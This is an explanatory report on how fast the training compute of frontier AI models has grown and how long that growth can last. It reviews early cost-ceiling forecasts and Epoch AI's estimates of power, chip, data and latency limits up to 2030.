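# How long the rapid growth of AI training compute can be sustained

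## What is growing, and how fast?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. A modern model is a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which determine its outputs. During training, developers run batches of examples through the network and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve the outputs. For a language model, the examples are mostly text and the basic task is to predict the next word. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it, and developers do it on specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Training compute for the largest models has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade.

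Training compute has grown because models trained with more of it tend to perform better. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale. But chips get cheaper far more slowly than training runs get bigger, so developers have had to spend more every year, and at some point they will have to stop increasing their spending. Forecasts of that point often merge three separate questions: whether compute can keep growing at a particular rate, whether a run of a given size is physically possible, and whether anyone will be willing to pay for it.

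### Units

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication. Totals run to dozens of digits, so researchers write them in shorthand. For example, 5e26 FLOP is a 5 followed by 26 zeros. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. Older papers use petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work done in a day (86,400 seconds) by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6e19 FLOP.

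By convention, training compute includes only the final training run. It excludes experiments and abandoned attempts, which researchers rarely report, and inference, which means running the finished model.

Some authors give growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly multiple. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of 3.4 months is about 11.5x a year, six months is 4x, and ten months is 2.3x. These differences compound, so over five years a six-month doubling time gives growth of about 1,000x, while a 3.4-month doubling time gives about 200,000x.

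### What the growth is made of

A run's size is a product:

training compute = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × share of the chips given to the run × length of the run × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods. Because the terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If the money doubles and each dollar buys 1.5 times the speed, compute triples.

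Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. That cost covers energy, staff and the portion of the chips' working life that each run used up. Epoch's round figure is about 2.5x. If compute grew 4x a year and spending 2.5x, the remaining factor of 1.6x came from getting more computation per dollar. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth, or between a half and four-fifths across the confidence interval.

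The same growth can also be broken down by physical quantities. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips in a training run rose 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. More chips and longer runs both count as spending in a breakdown by cost, since a longer run occupies expensive hardware for longer.

Several of these terms have limits. The share of a developer's chips in one run cannot pass 100%. Run length has a softer limit, because a shorter run that starts later on better chips will outperform a very long run on today's chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

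Spending has the most obvious limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million. If that cost grew 2.4x a year, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy, in about fourteen years. Spending that grows faster than the economy takes up a rising share of it, and that share has to level off below 100%. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the leading developers hold most of the world's AI computing power, their growth will depend much more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

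### How researchers measured the trend

The best-known early measurement is *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and disclosed enough for an estimate. Where they could, they counted operations by multiplying the number in one pass through the network by the number of examples, then by three to allow for the backward pass that computes the adjustments. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, days of training and an assumed utilisation, usually a third.

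OpenAI's series starts with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose training compute can be estimated in two ways. Its two graphics cards running for five and a half days give 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days, and counting operations gives 0.0054. Agreement that close is lucky, since the post aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. The series ends with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017, at about 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.6e23 FLOP. That is an increase of about 300,000x in about five years. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months (first published as 3.5), and the early forecasts of a cost limit started from that figure.

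Growth in training compute slowed almost as soon as the trend was named. A 2021 forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, compared newer models with OpenAI's chart and found that the largest training run had doubled in size less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, used about 3e23 FLOP, not quite twice AlphaGo Zero's total.

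Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, then repeated the measurement with about ten times as much data, covering more than 120 systems going back to the 1950s. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the general improvement of computer chips. After that, it doubled about every six months. The paper separates out a group of very large models that big companies built from about 2015, using 100 to 1,000 times the compute of their contemporaries. Training compute for this group doubled about every ten months, though Sevilla and colleagues were tentative about this trend because it depends on a judgment about which models count as large.

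The estimated growth rate depends on which models are counted. In 2024 Epoch AI tripled the dataset again and redefined the frontier as the ten largest models at any given time. Training compute for notable models in general had grown 4.1x a year since 2010. Compute for frontier models had grown faster than that until about 2018, and 4.2x a year afterwards. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers, and including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year. Epoch settled on 4x to 5x a year as the best summary, partly because compute growing 4x a year from GPT-3 would come close to its estimates for the two largest models of 2023, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

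A cruder check is to calculate the growth between two record-size runs. The table does this for four pairs, using the estimates above plus two for later models, about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 and nearly 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

| From | To | Growth | Doubling time | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 3,100x | 8 months | 2.8x |
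| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1,700x | 6 months | 4.2x |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 48x | 7.5 months | 3.0x |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2x | 14 months | 1.8x |

The first two rows end at the same model but give different growth rates because AlphaGo Zero, unlike GPT-3, used far more compute than was typical for its time. The 3.4-month doubling trend did not continue from any starting point, however. Had it continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of July 2025 would have taken about 3e31 FLOP, more than 50,000 times what Grok 4 used.

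### The largest runs in late 2026

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, and listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. More recently, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, put the training compute of GPT-6 Astra at more than fifty million times that of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

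A total of 1e27 FLOP is plausible given the hardware. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip performs roughly 2.5e15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would reach that total in a little under four months.

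If training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year since Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 2.5e27 to 3.3e27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest publicly estimated run is about a third of that. This gap is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a rival may have trained something bigger without publishing enough for an estimate, and the estimates are imprecise. Epoch labels its estimates "confident" if they should be accurate to within a factor of three either way, "likely" if within ten, and "speculative" if within about thirty. Even the estimate for GPT-4, the reference point for much of this literature, relies on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time.

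When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from a model's test scores. Epoch checked this method on models of known size and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. A few months later, Epoch guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest that GPT-4.5 used several times more compute than the earlier estimate. The method doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch gave no estimate for them.

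Apart from the measurement problem, growth in training compute did pause in 2025. Epoch AI dates the first model above 1e26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, to February of that year, but many of the best models used much less compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a change in where extra compute improved models most. Developers train a language model in two stages: pretraining on a huge body of text, then post-training for particular kinds of work. Until 2024, pretraining typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training. Then new post-training methods for reasoning let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training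 could now match what had taken $200 million and $2 million. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model instead of waiting to make them work on a bigger one.

Chips were also short. Josh You of Epoch estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a 1e27 FLOP run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company needed them for its users and experiments. Josh You did not expect another pretraining run of that size until 2027. Bhatia's number for GPT-6 Astra covers all training, not just pretraining, so it doesn't show whether that forecast was too cautious. Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 looks right.

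The same shift has made it harder to say what counts as one training run. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. A large part of the work is generating the attempts, which is the same computation as running the model for customers. This was already true of AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to simulate games. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, counting it doubles the total. Developers can also have a large model write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch leaves open whether the small model's total should include the large one's.

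Measuring total computing capacity avoids these problems, and that capacity grew without a pause. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. OpenAI's capacity rose 17-fold, from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025 about half of it served users, and the rest went to research and training. In 2024, at least, most research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips reported for GPT-6 Astra equal about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. A developer in that position could make its next run several times larger by using more of the chips it already has, but it could do so only once.

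## Were the early forecasts of a cost limit right?

The first forecasters of a limit used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to calculate when the largest training run would become unaffordable. They were right that such fast growth could not last. But growth had already slowed by 2020, when the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, so the forecasters' cost ceilings were not what slowed it. Training compute then grew about 4x a year, and by the same reasoning that rate could continue until roughly 2030.

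OpenAI had said in its original post that it expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but not soon, because the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

### Carey's estimate

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the trend could last. The calculation is short:

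years left = log10(most that anyone would spend ÷ current cost) ÷ tenfold increases in cost per year

Carey took $10 million as the current cost, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero that includes preliminary runs. DeepMind's hardware had cost up to $35 million but also served other projects. Renting the chips for the final run at public prices would also have cost about $35 million, probably ten times what Google paid internally.

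Carey considered two ceilings on spending for one experiment. A technology company might spend $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP (gross domestic product, a country's yearly output), about the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1/0.97 = 1.03 tenfold increases a year. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but only every 12 years in more recent data, which is between 1/12 = 0.08 and 1/4 = 0.25 tenfold decreases a year. Cost is compute multiplied by price, so subtracting the decreases in price from the increases in compute gives the growth in cost. Cost therefore grew by 0.95 to 0.78 tenfold increases a year, or one every 1.05 to 1.28 years.

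Carey's post gives 1.1 to 1.4 years instead, because a footnote uses 0.97 (years per tenfold increase) where the formula needs 1.03 (tenfold increases per year). The two numbers are so close that correcting the error shortens the results by less than a year.

| Most that anyone would spend | Tenfold increases from $10 million | Years left (Carey) | Years left (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (a technology company) | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
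| $200 billion (the US government) | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, with 1,000x cheaper hardware | 7.3 | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

The last row allows for special-purpose chips that make computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual fall in prices. Carey summarised the whole range as 3.5 to 10 years, or early 2022 to mid-2028. These were upper bounds, and Carey noted that the trend might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people hoped.

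Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more optimistic. He had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. By Carey's numbers, companies would have become unable to afford the trend before the five years were up, and the government could have afforded it for about a year after that.

### Lohn and Musser's three limits

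In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) reached a similar conclusion from cloud prices. One petaFLOP/s-day on Google's AI chips cost about $450 if they ran at full speed. On the trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. If the trend continued, one training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026.

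Cheaper computing would only slightly delay the date when the cost passes GDP. The trend doubled compute about 3.5 times a year. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every four years, that would offset only a quarter of a doubling a year, and the date would move from June to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027.

Their second limit was the supply of chips. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) reached data centers each year. They thought this was probably too high, because it assumed that data centers' share of Nvidia's chips equaled their share of its revenue. Even with that many chips, by December 2025 a single training run that kept up with the trend would have needed every accelerator in every data center for three years, the usual lifespan of a chip. A tenfold error in the estimate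 would change the date by only a year.

The third limit was communication between chips. When a model fits on one chip, each chip can hold a full copy and work on its own slice of the data. The largest models no longer fit, so developers have to split the model too. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model announced in 2021, took up 280 GPUs. The developers spread its layers over 35 servers and split each layer between eight GPUs. The chips have to keep exchanging results, and in a large enough system this traffic slows training. Lohn and Musser called this "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, but didn't say when it would take effect.

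### How the forecasts turned out

The 3.4-month trend ended well before most of these dates. If it had lasted Brockman's five years, compute would have grown more than 100,000-fold. But GPT-4, released near the end of that period, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

But a cost ceiling didn't end the trend. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a model on the trend would have used about 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, and GPT-3 used 3,640. Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train with the chips at full speed, but thought $4.6 million was more realistic. A model on the trend would have cost $9.4 million at full speed. A large technology company could easily have paid that, which was less than a thousandth of Carey's lower ceiling.

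Catching up with the trend soon became expensive. The 2021 forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimated that a training run would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to the trend, and would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Cost may help explain why nobody returned to the trend, but not why the largest models first fell behind it.

One weakness of the early forecasts was that OpenAI had estimated the 3.4-month doubling time from only 15 systems, as Epoch AI pointed out when it re-measured the trend in 2022. Epoch's larger sample gave a similar doubling time of 3.7 months for roughly the same years, but with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Leaving out the unusually large models, such as the AlphaGo systems, lengthened the doubling time to 4.5 months. Growth was fast in those years, but there was never strong evidence for a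 stable 3.4-month trend that could be extended into the 2020s.

Epoch AI later suggested another reason for the slowdown. Before about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Training runs above about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation, but if it's right, the early growth was a one-time catch-up with the hardware already available.

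Lohn and Musser did better with a forecast that didn't depend on the trend. They estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.9e25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI's later estimate is 2e25 FLOP. Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at "more than" $100 million.

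Lohn and Musser's forecast for GPT-4 was partly lucky, because they overestimated the model's size and underestimated its training data, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. They assumed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, while the reports that Meyer cites range from 1 to 1.8 trillion. They also used an early formula for how much data a model of a given size needs, and later research showed that developers should train smaller models on much more data.

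The early forecasters were wrong in their broader expectation that compute would keep growing more slowly and that progress would depend more on better algorithms and on adapting models to particular uses. They suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned to products such as Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code. GPT-4 arrived about a year later with more than 60 times GPT-3's compute, and GPT-6 Astra has since used about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3.

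Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, still saw signs of a slowdown. The gaps between OpenAI's numbered models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and a line that bent downwards fitted the largest models in Epoch AI's data better than a straight line did. Growth did slow, but compute still grew about 4x a year afterwards. GPT-5 came out about 880 days after GPT-4, so the gap did not double again. The pause in 2025 was closer to what Lohn and Musser had expected, but OpenAI has since gone back to larger runs.

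Communication between chips did not stop training runs from growing beyond their 2022 scale. Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 chips, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000. Traffic between chips may still set a limit at some larger scale.

### The same method at a slower rate

An argument that rules out compute growth of 11x a year is only weak evidence against growth of 4x. When compute grows about 4x a year, spending grows roughly 2.5x. Starting from $100 million, about the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, spending would take 7.5 years to reach the $100 billion limit, in late 2030. At Carey's corrected rates, the same thousandfold increase would take less than four years.

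The slower rate also makes the date less certain. Lohn and Musser could be wrong about a ceiling by a factor of ten and miss the date by only about 11 months. If spending grows 2.5x a year, the same error moves the date by two and a half years. The date also depends on the growth rate itself, since spending takes ten years to go from $100 million to $100 billion at 2x a year and just over six at 3x.

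The date also depends on what counts as the cost of a run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, counting energy and only the share of the chips' working life that the run used. Buying those chips and the equipment around them would have cost $800 million. If that purchase price grew 2.5x a year, it would reach $100 billion in mid-2028. *Slowdown After 2028* gets a similar result, with a training system costing $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It considers the first figure barely plausible and the second probably out of reach unless AI becomes much more capable. The purchase price is a better guide to how much money a developer has to raise, but it overstates the cost of a single run because the chips can do other work afterwards.

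*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), one of several such calculations by Epoch AI researchers, estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the growth in spending across all notable models, about 3.1x a year, gave 2032. The paper's best guess was 2040, with a 90% confidence interval of 2033 to 2062, because it assumed that growth would slow to about 1.6x a year. That rate now looks too slow. The best-guess forecast started from a $380 million run in 2025, close to Epoch's later figure of about $500 million for Grok 4. But if spending grows from there at the 2.4x a year that Cottier and colleagues measured, the date becomes 2032.

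According to Meyer, Lennart Heim, a coauthor of Epoch's 2022 measurement, projected in 2023 that the hardware cost of training one model could pass US GDP around the mid-2030s. Lohn and Musser's trend passed US GDP in June 2026, so the slower growth rate delays that point by roughly a decade. Heim did not expect spending to get that far, and said that spending even 1% of GDP on a single run would require the model's capabilities to be "quite good".

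The ceilings are the weakest part of all these calculations. Carey thought a company could afford to spend $20 billion on a training run, and no known run has come near that. Even Grok 4 cost only about a fortieth as much. But $20 billion was just the size of a large research budget in 2017, and companies can raise far more if they expect a return. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JP Morgan projection that data centers would need around $700 billion of funding in 2026 alone. That would pay for far more than one training run, but it shows how quickly a ceiling based on past budgets can go out of date.

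### What happens after the limit

Training compute could keep growing after developers reached a spending limit, because a fixed budget would buy more compute as chips got cheaper. Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla modelled this change from rising to fixed budgets for Epoch AI in 2022. They first re-ran Carey's method with a six-month doubling time, which gave 8, 12 or 18 more years of fast growth, depending on how quickly computing got cheaper and how much special-purpose chips helped. They gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%.

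They then assumed that growth would slow gradually towards the older rate, a doubling about every 20 months. In year *t* the growth rate is a weighted average of the fast and slow rates (a geometric mean), and the weight on the fast one is

*w* = exp(−(*t* − 2022)² ÷ 2(*R* − 2022)²)

where *R* is what they call the reversion date. The weight starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. At *R* it is about 0.61, although their post describes it as a half. Compute would then still be doubling about every ten months, so even the reversion date is only partway through the slowdown.

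Their median projection for the largest training run was 8e25 FLOP in 2025 (range 2e25 to 1.4e26) and 5e28 FLOP in 2030 (range 5e26 to 3e29). They presented these numbers as extrapolations, not as their best guess. This time the projection was too low, as Grok 4's roughly 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 was well above the range for that year.

A slowdown in compute would also make past AI progress a poor guide to the future. Garfinkel made this argument in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, in response to people who took OpenAI's trend as a sign that very capable AI was near. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also less sustainable. Garfinkel concluded that progress would probably slow soon, and noted that people in other fields, such as drug development, usually see rapidly rising research costs as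 a bad sign.

Garfinkel allowed for one exception, which was that faster growth would bring human-level AI sooner if some known amount of compute were enough for it. Carey had estimated several such thresholds. The median estimate for simulating a human brain for 18 years was about 7 million petaFLOP/s-days, or 6e26 FLOP, which the old trend would have reached around the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra passed it in 2026. But Carey's comparison assumed that the AI could learn as efficiently as a brain, and Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

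AI progress has not slowed in the way Garfinkel expected, partly because compute kept growing about 4x a year. But the argument applies to that rate too. Suppose each doubling of compute brings the same improvement. At 4x a year, compute doubles twice a year. If budgets stopped growing, only cheaper chips would add compute. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes compute would then grow 1.4x a year, which is about half a doubling, so the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs would fall to about a quarter of its present pace.

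## What physical limits stand in the way before 2030?

Most early forecasters asked when developers would run out of money. In 2024 Epoch AI instead asked whether training compute could physically keep growing 4x a year until 2030, and concluded that it probably could. It expected a training run of about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's total, to be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity as the first limit and chips as the second. So far the supply of both has matched or exceeded its forecast, but developers put a much smaller share of their chips into a single run than Epoch assumed they could.

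### Epoch's forecast

The largest runs of 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there gives 2e26 in 2025, 8e26 in 2026, 3e27 in 2027, 1.3e28 in 2028, 5e28 in 2029 and 2e29 in 2030. Grok 4 was well ahead of this path in July 2025, at about 5e26. Growth was slow after that, but GPT-6 Astra was still close to the path in September 2026, at nearly 1e27. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a similar estimate of about 1e27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

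Epoch AI studied four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency (unavoidable delays in the computation). For each one, the researchers chose low, middle and high values for every input, such as the yearly growth in chip production, and ran a simulation that drew random combinations of them. They linked some inputs, because if many more chips are built, power supply will probably grow too. This gave an 80% confidence interval for the largest training run that each limit would allow in 2030, and the lowest of the four limits determines how large a run is possible.

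| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

These are estimates of what developers could do, whether or not they choose to do it. Epoch estimated that the chips for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost around $200 billion and left open whether anyone would pay that much.

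### Power

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, but its share of the servers, network and cooling brings that to about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts (MW) for all 16,000. A 2e29 FLOP run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected it to need much less than 5,000 times the power, because chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and a run three times as long would spread its energy use over more days:

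5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

200 × 27 MW ≈ 6 gigawatts (GW)

All US data centers together were then using a little over 20 GW on average.

Epoch estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a 5 GW campus. Such a campus could perform about 2e29 FLOP in 300 days.

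A developer could get more power by spreading a training run over several sites. Epoch projected that US data center capacity would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the developer with the most chips had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it could use about 8 GW, though the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

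A large training run can be split across distant sites. Each site processes part of a batch, and the sites combine their results before the next batch starts. Epoch considered an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber connecting the main US data center regions. Combining results would take two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could fit about 240 million batches, enough for 6e31 FLOP. The sites also need enough bandwidth to exchange the results, and Epoch expected links that would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

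New power plants would be affordable, since Epoch expected power to add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, but building them in time is harder. A gas plant takes less than two years to build, not counting the time needed to get permits and turbines. New transmission lines took about ten years, plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transformers could take two years. Epoch therefore assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts already expected.

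### Chips

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 8e14 8-bit operations a second. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would therefore need about 16 million H100s to finish in six months, which Epoch AI rounded up to 20 million. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's AI chips, there would have to be about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide for it to have that many. Nvidia reportedly shipped 3.76 million data center GPUs in 2023, about a tenth of the yearly supply that Lohn and Musser had assumed.

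High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited the production of AI chips. The memory feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and the packaging joins the two. Both require specialised factories, and Epoch expected output to grow between 30% and 100% a year. Making the processors themselves was not a bottleneck, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them for Nvidia, needed only about 5% of its capacity for that type of chip to make 2 million H100s.

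In the middle projection, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents in a single training run, several times what a 2e29 FLOP run needs. The low end of the range was 20 million, barely enough for a run of that size.

### Data

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI assumed that developers would follow the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 tokens for each parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of unique text, which would be enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters:

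6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 8e28 FLOP

That is less than half of 2e29, so text from the web would run out around the end of 2029 on the 4x path.

Images and video could roughly double the supply of training data. Epoch estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that adds about 400 trillion tokens. But it is unclear how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning.

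After allowing for poor-quality data and for training on the same data several times, Epoch estimated the data supply at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Under the 20-token rule, a dataset twice as large supports a model twice as large, so compute grows with the square of the data. The 50-fold uncertainty about data therefore means a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the compute of the largest run.

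The rule itself may not hold. Many models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and these could run out of data at a tenth of the compute or less. However, a developer short of data could keep making the model larger, with some loss of efficiency.

Models can also generate training data. Epoch left this data out of its range but estimated how much compute generating it would take. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute used for an existing one. The existing model can produce good enough text if it uses ten times as much compute on each answer to work step by step. Generating the data would then take about as much compute as training on it, so total compute would roughly double. The method might fail if errors built up as models were trained on other models' output.

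Developers have since made some use of this approach through reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts. The data limit now looks less serious than it did in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is less clear what would replace human text in subjects where good answers are hard to recognise.

### Latency

Adding chips does not speed up every part of training. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, forward and then back, and the next batch has to wait for the adjustments. Developers can process more examples at once by making the batches larger, but beyond some size the extra examples barely improve each adjustment. A run therefore has a minimum length:

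training time ≥ delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Epoch AI considered a training run with batches of 60 million tokens, the size people believed OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have roughly 900 layers, so each batch would take about a tenth of a second. Training would require about 230 million batches and a total of 6e31 FLOP, and would take a little over nine months.

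That delay only covers communication between chips in the same server. Including traffic between servers raises it to about 400 microseconds and lowers the largest possible nine-month training run to 7e30 FLOP. If batch size can grow with model size, the limit rises again. Even the low end of Epoch's range is 15 times larger than the training run Epoch expected for 2030.

### How long a run can last

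Longer runs have been one source of growth, and this source will probably dry up first. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives a simple model of the trade-off between starting early and waiting for better chips and algorithms, in which a developer has a fixed deadline and chooses when to start. If waiting a year multiplies what a dollar of computing achieves by e^*g*, a run from time *S* to the deadline *T* achieves a total proportional to

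e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

The best length for a training run is 1/*g* years, where *g* is the combined continuous annual growth rate of price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's later estimates are that price-performance improves 1.35x a year and algorithms improve 3x, which makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. Training runs for frontier language models have grown 1.4x longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

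*Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, a forum post, disputes two of the model's assumptions but concludes that a limit of about a year will still roughly hold. Past runs were consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a one-year limit, which training runs would reach around 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 4.8x to 3.2x a year, unless developers added chips faster.

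The forecast for 2030 depends on when the 4x path loses its factor of 1.4. If that happened in mid-2027, the largest run in 2030 would be about 7.5e28 FLOP instead of 2e29. If it happened in 2029, the largest run would be about 1.5e29 FLOP. The 300-day run on a 5 GW campus also looks slightly too long. In 100 days, about the length of GPT-4's training, the same campus could do only 7e28 FLOP.

### Data centers since 2024

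The largest data centers have grown quickly enough to support the 4x path. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Colossus 1, Elon Musk's data center in Memphis, had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Epoch expected its successor, Colossus 2, to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. A six-month training run using all of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.4e28 FLOP, as much as the path requires in 2028.

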